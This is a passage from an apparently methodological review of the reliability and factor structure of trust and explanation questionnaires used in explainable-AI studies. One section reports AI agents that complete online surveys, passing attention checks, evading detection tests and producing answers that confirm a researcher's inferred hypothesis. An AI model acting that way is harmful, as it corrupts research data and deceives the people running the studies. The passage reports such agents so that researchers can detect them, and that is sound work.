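The S-TIAS has no such evidence yet, although McGrath and colleagues intend it for tracking how trust develops, breaks down and recovers. Changes in a score are usually less reliable than the score itself. If two ratings have equal variances, a reliability of ρ and a correlation of r with each other, the reliability of the difference between them is

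(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

With ρ = 0.7 and r = 0.5, this is only 0.4.

The same formula applies to the experiment by Truss and colleagues. If the reliability of change was 0.8, their results are consistent with a single liking behind both ratings. If it was 0.4, they are not, because a single liking would then leave an apparent direct effect on trust of about 0.15 points, which is outside their interval. Low reliability would therefore count against the single-liking account, unless the two ratings shared some of their errors. They probably did, since people gave both ratings in the same sitting.

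### Ranking people and ranking systems

A questionnaire with a high α or a high retest correlation is good at ranking people, for example from the least to the most trusting. XAI researchers usually want to rank systems or explanations, and differences between people are noise in that ranking. A questionnaire can therefore rank people very well but systems or explanations poorly.

In the XEQ trial, Wijekoon and colleagues made a good version and a deliberately poor version of both the course chatbot and a system for welfare applications. The poor versions gave less varied explanations that did not match what users wanted or knew. Each participant saw one version of one system. The good versions scored 71 out of 90 on average and the poor ones 58. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell from one person's 18 answers whether that person had seen a good or a poor version, but it was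 right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They report a standardised difference of d = 1.76 between the versions, which would allow much more accurate guessing than the classifier achieved. The p-value of their t-test implies a d of about 0.8, which fits the classifier's accuracy. With d = 0.8, the version accounts for only about 14% of the variance in scores. Most of the rest comes from differences between people, which are highly consistent across items and so produce the α of 0.956.

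Researchers can overcome this by averaging over many people. If the variance within each version is 1, a difference of 0.8 between two versions gives a between-version variance of 0.8²/4 = 0.16. The reliability of an average over n people per version is then

0.16 / (0.16 + 1/n)

This reaches 0.80 with 25 people per version. It takes 400 per version if the two explanations differ by only 0.2 standard deviations, which is more realistic for competing designs.

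McGrath and colleagues' vignettes differed much more, so the version accounted for between 36% and 61% of the variance in TPA scores within each application. Big differences between versions also raise α, because people's answers to all items rise and fall together, making the items more strongly correlated. If McGrath and colleagues computed α over everyone in a study, the value among people who had read the same kind of vignette would be nearer 0.89 than 0.94.

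We would also want to know whether raters agree, for example on whether heatmaps are clearer than written explanations. We can't tell from either trial, because each participant rated only one system. Researchers would need the same people to rate several systems, which would also reduce the number of participants needed. Suppose that differences between people account for 50% of the variance in single ratings, differences between systems for 10% and everything else for 40%. If different people rate each system, each system's average needs 36 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80. If the same people rate every system, 16 raters are enough, because a person's tendency to give high ratings raises every system's score equally and doesn't affect the comparison.

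Truss and colleagues used the more efficient design, so their averages for each scenario are far more reliable than any one person's ratings. This helps explain why the averages for understanding and trust correlate so closely.

### Reliability after translation and rewording

A scale's published α applies to its original wording and the people who answered it. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, used a German version of the TPA, with separate subscales for trust and distrust, to compare a visual explanation of an image classifier with plain accuracy figures. They replaced "the system" with "the explanation" throughout and lost one trust item to a technical error. Among 196 participants, α was 0.684 for the five distrust items. For the five trust items, they report 0.729 in one place and 0.788 in another. The ESS, also in German, had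 an α of 0.746 with eight items, which implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.27.

The small number of items explains only part of the drop. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if the five distrust items were extended to 12 of the same quality, α would be 0.84, well below the original's 0.94. Some of the reworded items are also hard to understand. For example, participants had to rate whether an explanation's actions can have negative consequences. The study's conditions also differed less than McGrath and colleagues' vignettes did, and smaller differences tend to lower α.

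Unreliable scores make real effects look smaller. An observed standardised difference equals the true difference multiplied by the square root of the reliability, and for the distrust items that square root is 0.83. Newen and colleagues found that people distrusted the visual explanation slightly more, by 0.26 standard deviations, so the true difference would be about 0.31. They describe the result as statistically significant, but its p-value was 0.070 and their threshold was 0.05.

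### Careless and AI-completed answers

The formulas above assume that people read the items. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data are likely junk, depending on the platform. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, traced many bad responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to people abroad with limited English, who answered yes more often than no.

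Careless answers don't always lower α. Someone who ticks 6 for every item looks perfectly consistent on a questionnaire like the S-TIAS, where agreement always means trust. On the TPA, the same person agrees both that the system is reliable and that it is deceptive. Suppose a questionnaire has two oppositely worded groups of five and seven items, and 10% of respondents tick the same number throughout, with the same average and spread as everyone else. After reverse-scoring, the correlations within each group rise from 0.70 to 0.73, and those between the groups fall from 0.45 to about 0.31. α falls only from 0.94 to 0.92, but the correlation between the two groups' scores, corrected for measurement error, falls from 0.64 to 0.42. Careless answering can therefore make one construct look like two.

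Straightlining, or giving the same answer to every item, can make two constructs look like one. If careful respondents' ratings of understanding and trust correlate at 0.40, and both items are positively worded, the correlation rises to 0.46 when 10% of the sample straightlines.

AI programs that take surveys are a newer source of bad data. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one on a commercial language model. It had an invented age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers and imitated human typing. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. On three psychological questionnaires, its answers had α values of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.49. The lowest came from a scale measuring the wish for chaos, because the model always refused to endorse two of the items. Researchers therefore can't use α to find such respondents,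 and including them can raise α.

Researchers disagree about how common AI agents are among online survey respondents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on 211 people they had met in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that separated the two groups well. Of the verified humans, 2.4% failed at least one of these five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on the CloudResearch service that draws on MTurk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

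A study funded by Prolific found much less. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged responses were less coherent than those of real chatbots, which suggests they came from older scripted bots. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders use its detector. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, argue that finishing one survey is much easier for an AI than keeping up a credible account on a platform that monitors its members over time. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support them. Only one agent escaped all the tests it tried to evade. Its designer knew the tests in advance, and it cost $6.23 per survey, while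 each survey paid $1.

On the worst platforms, the effect on ratings can be large. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed, and excluding them removed the significant difference between the MTurk-based service and the verified humans. Ratings of trust in AI could be distorted in a similar way. Westwood also found that a language model can infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce answers that confirm it. In XAI experiments, it is often easy to guess the hypothesis that people who get an explanation will understand the system better and trust it more. AI respondents that confirmed this hypothesis would raise both ratings together, making the two look more closely related than they are. This is mainly a concern for more recent studies, because McGrath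 and colleagues collected their data on Prolific in 2023, before the commercial browsing agents that Zhang and colleagues tested were available.

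## Does each questionnaire measure a single thing?

If a trust score combines two attitudes, its correlation with perceived interpretability could come from either of them. A questionnaire can have a high reliability coefficient (α) even if it measures several constructs, so researchers have to examine which items go together, usually with confirmatory factor analysis (CFA).

### How CFA compares one factor with two

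In CFA, the researcher decides beforehand which items reflect which factor. Software then looks for the loadings that bring the model's correlations as close as possible to the observed ones. Suppose every item has a variance of 1. If all items reflect one factor, the correlation between items i and j should be

r = λᵢλⱼ

Two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.56. In a two-factor model, the same formula holds for items that share a factor. For items on different factors, it becomes

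r = λᵢλⱼφ

where φ is the correlation between the factors. With φ = 0.5, the same two items would correlate at only 0.28.

The one-factor model is a two-factor model with φ fixed at 1 (or at −1, if nobody has reverse-scored the negative items). The two-factor model can't fit worse, so a better fit alone is only weak evidence for two factors. We need to know how much better it fits and how far φ is from 1.

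Software summarises the mismatch between the model and the data in a statistic called χ². It grows with the sample, so with thousands of answers almost any model fails the χ² test, and researchers rely on three other indices. The first is the root mean square error of approximation:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Here N is the number of responses. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of variances and covariances in the data minus the number of estimated quantities. Twelve items have 78 variances and covariances. A one-factor model has 12 loadings and 12 error variances to estimate, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom. A two-factor model adds φ, which leaves 53. RMSEA is the misfit per degree of freedom, after an allowance for chance.

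The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which no items correlate. A CFI of 0.90 means that the model removes 90% of the baseline's misfit. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model implies. A model that fits well has a low RMSEA, a low SRMR and a CFI close to 1.

### Trust and distrust in the TPA

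Jian and colleagues intended the TPA to measure one dimension, from distrust to trust. They had asked people how strongly various words related to trust and to distrust, and the two sets of ratings correlated at about −0.95. But this correlation was across words. People associated different words with trust than with distrust, which doesn't show that someone who trusts a particular machine more also distrusts it less.

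When other researchers gave people the final 12 statements, the answers formed two factors. In 2008, Spain and colleagues found this for automation. In 2023, Perrig and colleagues found it for an AI that values real estate, although they had to remove two items to get an acceptable fit. The factor analyses in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also favoured two factors.

Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,485 US residents. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated vehicle. One of the two systems was trustworthy and the other was not. The trustworthy chatbot answered basic questions correctly, while the untrustworthy one gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The trustworthy vehicle drove through a city without failures, while the untrustworthy one approached a crosswalk, apparently without slowing down for a pedestrian.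 Participants filled in the TPA after each video, which gave 2,970 responses.

| Model of the TPA | χ² | df | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 2,857 | 54 | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Two factors | 1,257 | 53 | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.952 |
| Scharowski and colleagues' criterion | | | below 0.06 | at most 0.08 | at least 0.95 |

The one-factor model of the TPA fits poorly by every index. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that seven of its items measure trust and five measure distrust, and they strongly advise against combining the two into one score.

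The two-factor model fits clearly better, but its RMSEA of 0.103 is still far above their criterion of 0.06. With their χ² values, the formula above gives 0.132 for one factor and 0.087 for two. The published values are higher, presumably because they include a correction for answers that don't follow a normal distribution. Both two-factor values exceed 0.06, so two factors don't fully account for how people answered.

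Mixing four different videos in one analysis does not seem to be the cause of the poor fit. In a longer analysis of the same data, Scharowski and colleagues dropped two items and fitted the two-factor model to each video separately. The model came close to meeting all the criteria only for the untrustworthy chatbot (RMSEA 0.064). For the other three videos, RMSEA was between 0.109 and 0.120. One of the dropped items was "I am familiar with the system", the item closest to perceived interpretability.

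A more likely cause is that some pairs of items mean almost the same thing, such as "dependable" and "reliable", or "deceptive" and "underhanded". Answers to each pair will correlate more strongly than a shared factor implies, which would raise RMSEA even without a third construct.

The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, or about −0.76 after correcting for measurement error (reliabilities ω = 0.95 and 0.89). This is well short of −1, and even −0.70 overstates how closely the two attitudes are related within any one person. That is because half of the responses concerned a system that failed badly and half concerned one that worked, and people gave the failing systems less trust and more distrust.

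We can separate this effect from differences between people by using the published means and standard deviations for each video. In the ten-item version, trust and distrust correlated at −0.67 overall, but only at about −0.41 among people who had watched the same video, or roughly −0.5 after correction for measurement error. At −0.41, a person's trust score accounts for about a sixth of the variation in distrust scores. The systems in most XAI experiments differ far less than these videos did, so the correlation in those experiments will probably be closer to −0.41 than to −0.70.

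The lower figure may be a little too low. Average trust in the untrustworthy systems was about 1.8 on a scale that starts at 1, so many participants could not have rated them any lower, and this floor effect weakens correlations.

### Could the wording explain the second factor?

In the TPA, all five distrust items are worded negatively and all seven trust items positively, so an analysis of these 12 items cannot distinguish a distrust factor from a "negative wording" factor. A second factor could appear because some people overlook the direction of negative items or choose high numbers whatever the statement.

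Scharowski and colleagues accept that this is an alternative explanation. They note that it has distorted the apparent structure of questionnaires on usability and on the look of websites, where other researchers argued against separate factors because no theory supported them. Scharowski and colleagues reply that theory does support separating trust from distrust. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that people use both to cope with uncertainty. Trust lets them disregard bad outcomes, whereas distrust makes them concentrate on those outcomes and protect themselves. Lewicki and colleagues associated trust with emotions such as hope and confidence, and distrust with fear and cynicism. Brain-imaging research also links the two to different regions. Scharowski and colleagues add that the structure of a construct is ultimately a theoretical question, not a statistical one.

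This is a reasonable defence of scoring the two separately, but it weakens the CFA as evidence. If the same statistical pattern is treated as an artefact for usability and a discovery for trust, the interpretation rests on theory rather than on the pattern. The case for two constructs therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the items are worded.

Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a chatbot to write poems but always double-checks its scientific references. They describe this person as high in both trust and distrust. But the person trusts the chatbot with one task and distrusts it with another, which could be described just as well by rating each task on a single dimension. A better example would be someone who relies on a chatbot for a task and suspects its motives in that same task.

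They also measured participants' emotions. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive emotions and −0.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated at −0.17 and 0.46. If distrust were the reverse of trust, we would expect the same numbers with the signs switched, so they see the difference in size as support for two constructs.

However, response habits could also produce this pattern. Suppose that trust and distrust were exact opposites, correlating with positive emotions at 0.29 and −0.29, and that some people's preference for high numbers added 0.12 to each correlation. The results would be 0.41 and −0.17, as observed. For negative emotions, correlations of −0.39 and 0.39 and a shift of 0.07 would also match the observed results. Habits of this size wouldn't explain everything, since they would only move the correlation between trust and distrust from −1 to about −0.8. But because they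 could produce the same emotion data, those data can't show which of the two accounts is right.

The most direct test would use items that separate wording from content. A researcher could add a negative statement about competence, such as "The AI often fails at its task", and a positive one about motives, such as "The AI has my interests at heart". If the second factor comes from wording, the competence item will group with "deceptive" and the motives item with "reliable". If it comes from distrust, the items should group by content. A simpler test would give a random half of the participants only positive statements and check whether two factors remain.

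An experiment could also separate reasons for low trust from reasons for suspicion. One group might use a chatbot that openly admits it is bad at arithmetic, and another a very capable chatbot whose maker earns a commission on the products it recommends. If trust and distrust are two constructs, the first chatbot should mainly lower trust and the second should mainly raise distrust. Scharowski and colleagues' videos could not test this because the untrustworthy systems simply failed, which changed both scores.

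Until someone collects such data, reporting the two scores separately is safer. Separate scores are only slightly less reliable than a combined score if trust and distrust are one construct, but a combined score can hide an effect if they are two. For example, an explanation showing that a loan model has no access to applicants' ethnicity might make people less suspicious of the model without making them more confident in its predictions.

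### Other trust questionnaires

The TAI has done better than the TPA. Perrig and colleagues found that it had good psychometric quality after they removed one of its eight items. Scharowski and colleagues kept all eight in their longer analysis, and a single factor met every criterion for all four videos, except RMSEA for the trustworthy chatbot.

But the TAI could hardly have produced a second factor. It has only one negative item, "I am wary of the system", and one item on predictability. A single item can't form a factor, because the model treats whatever that item doesn't share with the others as error. The result shows that most of the items measure the same thing, but not that this thing includes distrust or perceived interpretability.

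The TPA's trust items seem to measure that same thing. TAI and TPA trust scores correlated at 0.93, and by the calculation used above, the correlation among people who had watched the same video was still about 0.87.

The results differ for the scale that Chancey and colleagues adapted from Madsen and Gregor's. They kept three of its subscales and renamed them to match Lee and See's grounds of trust, so reliability became performance, understandability became process, and faith became purpose. The reanalysis that compared this scale with the TPA pooled four flight-simulator experiments, in which 129 students worked with the same imperfect alarm system. It used a multilevel CFA, which separates differences between people from trial-to-trial changes in one person's ratings. Scharowski and colleagues' CFA, by contrast, treated two responses from the same person as if they came from different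 people.

Trust and distrust were again separate factors in the TPA, and performance, process and purpose were separate factors in Chancey and colleagues' scale. The two scales were only weakly related. The TPA's trust factor predicted performance, process and purpose, with small to medium effects, but its distrust factor predicted none of them.

The process items come from the understandability subscale, so their separation from the other two factors is some evidence that people distinguish understanding a machine from thinking that it performs well. But 129 people is a small sample for such a complicated model, and the students dealt with a simple alarm rather than an AI that explains itself.

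Trust ratings sometimes fail to separate qualities that are distinct in theory. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 US adults debate a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. Before the debate, participants rated it on an 11-item trust scale based on ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities described by Mayer and colleagues. In a three-factor confirmatory factor analysis, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so Liu and colleagues merged them into "human-like trust" and kept ability as a separate factor, "functionality trust".

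The three-factor model fit about as well as the two-factor model, with a CFI of 0.957 against 0.955 and an RMSEA of 0.107 against 0.106. The estimated correlation between the factors was the reason to reject it.

Benevolence and integrity may still be distinct. Participants had read only a short description of a fictional model and had not yet talked to it. They couldn't know whether it would mean well but break its own rules, or the reverse, so they probably rated their general impression of its character. People who had used a chatbot for months might distinguish the two traits.

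The same analysis shows how much near-duplicate items can affect fit. One benevolence item was about whether the chatbot cares about people's well-being, and another was about whether it is sincerely concerned with their problems. When Liu and colleagues allowed the errors of these two items to correlate, RMSEA fell from 0.106 to 0.076 without any change to the factors. Similar pairs may account for much of the TPA's misfit. However, a researcher who adjusts a model after seeing where it fails should test the new version on new data.

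Liu and colleagues also have the kind of evidence for two factors that the TPA lacks. Participants rated the supposedly American chatbot 0.26 standard deviations higher than the Chinese one on human-like trust, but rated both the same on functionality trust. If both scores reflected only a general liking of the chatbot, we would expect both to differ.

### Questionnaires on explanations

Researchers have tested the structure of the interpretability questionnaires much less, including that of the ESS, which XAI researchers use most. After experts rated its content, Hoffman and colleagues reported an α of 0.86 and ran what they called a test of discriminant validity. Eight students and junior researchers from their own institute rated good and bad explanations of everyday technologies, such as cruise control. Experts had written the good explanations, and the researchers had made the bad ones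 sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors.

The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, at 1.5 standard deviations, but with eight people it didn't reach statistical significance (p < 0.08). The average of 42.75 is also higher than the maximum score of 40 on the ESS as researchers now use it, which has eight items with five answer options. The volunteers must have used a different version, perhaps with the ninth item that Hoffman and colleagues later left out. The reported average correlation between items, 0.71, doesn't fit the reported α of 0.86 either. Eight items with that average would normally have an α of about 0.95, and an α of 0.86 implies an average of about 0.43.

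This test can show that people give better explanations higher scores, but they would also do that if they were rating general liking. It therefore would not show that the ESS measures one thing, even with more people and consistent numbers. It also doesn't test discriminant validity in the psychometric sense, because the volunteers rated only their satisfaction with explanations.

As with the TPA, the same α could come from two groups of items. The first four ESS items cover understanding, satisfaction, detail and completeness, and the last four cover use, goals, accuracy and when to trust. If items correlate at 0.60 within each group and 0.31 between them, the groups measure attributes that correlate at only about 0.5. A factor analysis with a few hundred people could confirm or rule this out, but later factor analyses of the ESS are hard to find. Researchers still score it in different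 ways. Some average all eight items, while Abarca and colleagues treated them as eight separate dimensions.

There is even less evidence that the System Causability Scale measures a single thing. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, illustrated how to score it with the ratings of one doctor, who used it to assess a well-known calculator for the risk of heart disease. The ratings added up to 43 out of 50, or 0.86. One person's answers can't show which items go together, and the paper contains no factor analysis.

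However, it reports a warning about the System Usability Scale, the model for the questionnaire. Researchers had assumed for years that the scale measured one thing, until a factor analysis of two datasets found two factors, usability and learnability. The two scores correlated at 0.664, or about 0.83 after correcting for measurement error. The two learnability items, about needing technical support and having to learn a lot first, are both negative statements. Negative wording alone can't explain the factor, though, since the three other negative items grouped with usability.

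It is also unclear whether the causability items should form one factor. One covers whether the user could change the level of detail, another whether explanations arrived in good time, and a third whether the data included all relevant causal factors. An explanation can arrive quickly but leave out an important cause. If the scale is a checklist of separate features, low correlations between its items are not a defect, and the total can still be useful. But the total would then describe a mixture of features, and its correlation with trust would not show whether people trust systems more when they feel they understand them.

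Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo took psychometrics more seriously in *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (2023). They revised their questionnaire after a pilot study, checked its reliability with α and compared the answers with quantitative metrics of the explanations. They also ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of items without assigning items to groups in advance. This is a sensible start, but an exploratory analysis can fit chance patterns in one sample, so the structure it finds needs a CFA on new data. Vilone and Longo describe explainability as having many facets and wrote questions to cover them. Adding the answers into one score assumes that these facets are strongly related, which a CFA would test.

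In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), 200 people rated a fictional classification system in five scenarios that differed in how predictable the system was. Some items were about the system's behaviour, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner", and one, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", was about understanding. A three-factor model fit slightly better than a one-factor model on CFI and RMSEA. But AIC and BIC, two indices that penalise extra parameters, favoured one factor, and the three factors correlated strongly, so the researchers settled on a single dimension.

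The ratings didn't separate clearly, even though predicting a system and knowing its reasons are different abilities. The study design may be partly responsible. When researchers vary predictability across scenarios, all the ratings rise and fall with it, just as trust and distrust did across the four videos. By contrast, someone who uses one system for weeks might learn to predict it without any idea of its reasons.

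The most thorough work on the interpretability side concerns a model's inputs rather than its explanations. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how well people understand the features that a model uses, such as an applicant's debt or credit score. If a bank tells an applicant that their "character" score was too low, the explanation is useless unless they know what that means. The researchers interviewed six experts, held two small focus groups and tried out the items on 89 people. They then recruited 1,440 people online, each of whom rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. They ran an exploratory analysis on half of the sample and then a CFA on the other half, steps that Vilone and Longo's questionnaire still needs.

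The result was an eight-item scale for numerical features and a nine-item scale for categorical ones, such as type of degree. Each scale has two factors.

| Scale | Model | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features | One factor | 0.320 | 0.185 | 0.865 | |
| | Two factors | 0.092 | 0.034 | 0.989 | 0.48 |
| Categorical features | One factor | 0.211 | 0.089 | 0.935 | |
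| | Two factors | 0.079 | 0.028 | 0.991 | 0.71 |

For numerical features, the two-factor model's RMSEA exceeds the limit of 0.08 that Rossberg and colleagues set. They attribute this to the small number of degrees of freedom and the five-point answers, and rely on SRMR instead. The 90% interval for RMSEA, 0.081 to 0.103, lies entirely above the limit, so chance probably doesn't explain the miss. The limits also vary between papers. Rossberg and colleagues cite Hu and Bentler's 1999 study for an RMSEA of up to 0.08 and a CFI of at least 0.90, while Scharowski and colleagues cite the same study for 0.06 and 0.95. The one-factor model fails under either set of limits.

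Respondents agreed with the items on the first factor if they knew what the feature meant and how it was measured. The second factor has three items:

- "In my opinion, the feature should be used to predict the outcome"
- "I think that the feature is important for the outcome"
- "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome"

Rossberg and colleagues interpret this factor as understanding how the feature relates to the outcome, but the three items seem to measure approval, which is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to understanding. Someone can understand what age is and how it might affect a hiring decision, and still think an employer shouldn't use it. The researchers had set aside a focus group's suggestion to ask about fairness because they considered it unrelated to understanding, yet the final scale includes a fairness item.

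If this reading is right, people's ratings of what they understand and what they approve of are distinct, at least for features. Negative wording can't explain the distinction, because agreement counts in favour of the feature on every item. The analysis treats three ratings from each person as independent, which is a weakness, but Rossberg and colleagues repeated it 500 times with one randomly chosen rating per person and got nearly the same structure. The main limitation is that participants rated single features before there was any model or explanation to judge, so their answers can't show whether people would also separate understanding a model from trusting it.

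## How can one tell whether two ratings measure different things?

A single correlation between scores on two questionnaires is not enough to show whether people separate understanding a model from trusting it. If the scores correlate at 0.7, the two constructs may be closely related, or people may answer both questionnaires in the same way. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring each trait with at least two methods, so that researchers can see how much of a correlation comes from the traits and how much from the method.

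### Two traits and two methods

Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, peers and teachers as examples of different methods. In XAI, the methods could be a questionnaire and an interview scored by a researcher who hasn't seen the questionnaire answers. The numbers in the matrix below are invented, and the reliabilities are in brackets on the diagonal.

| | Understanding, questionnaire | Trust, questionnaire | Understanding, interview | Trust, interview |
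|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Trust, questionnaire | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Understanding, interview | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Trust, interview | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.80) |

Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, summarise Campbell and Fiske's criteria as three comparisons:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more highly than measures of different traits by different methods.
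- They should also correlate more highly than measures of different traits by the same method.
- The pattern of correlations between traits should be very similar for every method.

The invented data meet the first criterion, since 0.45 and 0.50 are higher than 0.25 and 0.30. They fail the second because the two questionnaires correlate at 0.70, so a person's trust questionnaire score predicts their understanding questionnaire score better than an interview about understanding does. The third criterion needs at least three traits, because with two, each method gives only one correlation between traits.

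Random error can distort these comparisons if one method is less reliable than another. Marsh and colleagues have extended the framework to latent correlations, which exclude random error because they are correlations between factors. In this example, correcting for error raises the correlations of 0.45 and 0.50 to 0.53 and 0.59, and the 0.70 to 0.78, so the questionnaires still fail these comparisons.

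Few researchers collect such data. Rönkkö and Cho catalogued the tests of discriminant validity in 105 papers published from 2013 to 2016 in three leading journals of organisational research. Only one paper used a multitrait-multimethod matrix. XAI researchers also usually use a single method, a questionnaire that people fill in once.

### A definition for one method

Under Rönkkö and Cho's definition, two measures have discriminant validity if the correlation between their scores, corrected for measurement error, is low enough for them to count as measures of different things. The scores can therefore correlate to some extent. The definition sets no cutoff, so researchers have to decide what counts as low enough. Discriminant validity is a property of a pair of measures, not of the constructs behind them. If the TAI and the ESS fail, a better pair of questionnaires on trust and explanations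 might still pass.

The simplest correction divides the observed correlation r by the reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ of the two scores:

r corrected = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Rönkkö and Cho's simulations show how much measurement error can lower a correlation. They generated answers to pairs of three-item scales that measured exactly the same thing. The two scores correlated at 0.84 on average when every item had a loading of 0.8, but at only 0.41 when the loadings were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4.

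Scharowski and colleagues report α values of 0.94 and 0.88 for the TPA's trust and distrust scores, which correlate at −0.70. These values give almost the same corrected correlation as ω did:

−0.70 / √(0.94 × 0.88) = −0.70 / 0.910 = −0.77

They also report that TPA trust correlates at 0.85 with situational trust. They describe the reliability of the situational scales only as good, a word they use for values above 0.80. If it was 0.90, the corrected correlation is

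0.85 / √(0.94 × 0.90) = 0.85 / 0.920 = 0.92

A reliability of 0.80 would give 0.98, and one of 0.95 would give 0.90. Either way, the two trust scores are very close, though not necessarily identical.

The correction gives the wrong result if the reliability estimate is wrong. α is too low when some items reflect the construct much better than others, which makes the corrected correlation too high, sometimes above 1. An α from a single sitting can also be too high, because it does not count errors that last for a day. If XEQ scores correlate at 0.60 with a trust scale whose reliability is 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.65 using the XEQ's internal consistency of 0.956, but 0.73 using its retest correlation of 0.756. The higher figure would be right if people had answered the two scales on different days. If they answered both on the same day, a good mood may have raised both scores and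 inflated the 0.60 itself. Rönkkö and Cho note that such errors can bias the estimate in either direction, and that little can be done about them with data from one occasion.

### HTMT and the Fornell-Larcker comparison

Two other statistics are common. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations between items directly:

HTMT = r̄₁₂ / √(r̄₁ r̄₂)

Here r̄₁₂ is the average correlation between items on different scales, and r̄₁ and r̄₂ are the average correlations between items within each scale. If items correlate at 0.70 within both scales and at 0.45 between them, HTMT is 0.45 / 0.70, or 0.64.

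Rönkkö and Cho prove that HTMT is just the corrected correlation from the formula above, with a version of α as the reliability, although its name suggests a link to Campbell and Fiske's matrix. HTMT needs only one method and can't detect a method effect. It also has α's weakness. Take two scales that measure the same construct, each with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Within a scale, the items correlate at 0.54, 0.27 and 0.18, an average of 0.33. Between the scales, the average is the square of the mean loading, 0.6² = 0.36. HTMT is therefore 0.36 / 0.33 = 1.09, although the true correlation is 1. With the same loadings, two constructs that correlate at 0.80 would get an HTMT of 0.87.

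The error is much smaller when loadings are similar. In the exploratory analysis by Scharowski and colleagues, six of the seven TPA trust items loaded between 0.84 and 0.92, and the seventh, on familiarity, loaded at 0.56. For two scales with loadings like these, HTMT would be less than 1% too high.

The Fornell-Larcker comparison uses the average variance extracted (AVE), which for standardised items is the average of their squared loadings:

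AVE = Σλ² / (Σλ² + Σθ)

Two scales pass if the AVE of each is higher than φ², the squared correlation between their factors. If all the loadings equal λ, AVE is λ², so the scales pass whenever φ is smaller than λ. The cutoff for the correlation therefore depends on the quality of the items. Rönkkö and Cho give two examples. Scales with loadings of 0.72 and a factor correlation of 0.75 fail because their AVE, 0.518, is less than φ², 0.563. Scales with loadings of 0.92 and a factor correlation of 0.91 pass, although almost any researcher would worry more about the second pair.

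Many researchers also misapply the comparison by squaring the raw correlation, which random error has lowered. In the TPA, for example, an α of 0.88 for the distrust items would imply an AVE of 0.595 if the items had equal loadings. The squared correlation between distrust and trust is 0.592 after correction for random error, so the scales would pass by 0.003. Using the squared raw correlation of 0.49 would inflate that margin to 0.105.

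### The confidence interval of the factor correlation

Rönkkö and Cho recommend fitting a confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) that includes both scales, with each factor's variance fixed at 1, and finding the 95% confidence interval of the correlation between the factors. They classify the pair of scales by the upper limit of that interval, or by the absolute value of the lower limit if the correlation is negative.

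| Limit of the interval | Classification | What Rönkkö and Cho advise |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | No problem | Report that there was no evidence of a problem |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Marginal | Discuss the likely cause; treating the scales as distinct is probably safe |
| 0.9 to 1 | Moderate | Check earlier studies of the same constructs or scales before interpreting the results |
| 1 or above | Severe | Rethink the definitions, the measurement or both, because the data cannot distinguish the scales |

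The cutoffs are based on which correlations researchers have treated as a problem in practice. One team saw a problem when job satisfaction and organisational commitment correlated at 0.91, but another saw none when they correlated at 0.78. Between those values, researchers accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at 0.83, while others criticised grit as redundant with conscientiousness at 0.84. Rönkkö and Cho call their cutoffs guidelines, which researchers can adjust for theoretical reasons.

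We can apply the cutoffs roughly to the TPA. If we treat the reliabilities as exact and count each of the 1,485 participants once, the interval for trust and distrust runs from about −0.74 to just short of −0.80, which barely puts the pair in the lowest class. Trust and situational trust are at least a moderate problem for any reliability up to 0.95. Scharowski and colleagues chose the situational scales because earlier work found situational trust to be related to general trust but distinct from it. They counted the high correlation as support for the validity of their trust scores, but it also gives reason to doubt that the two kinds of trust are distinct in these data.

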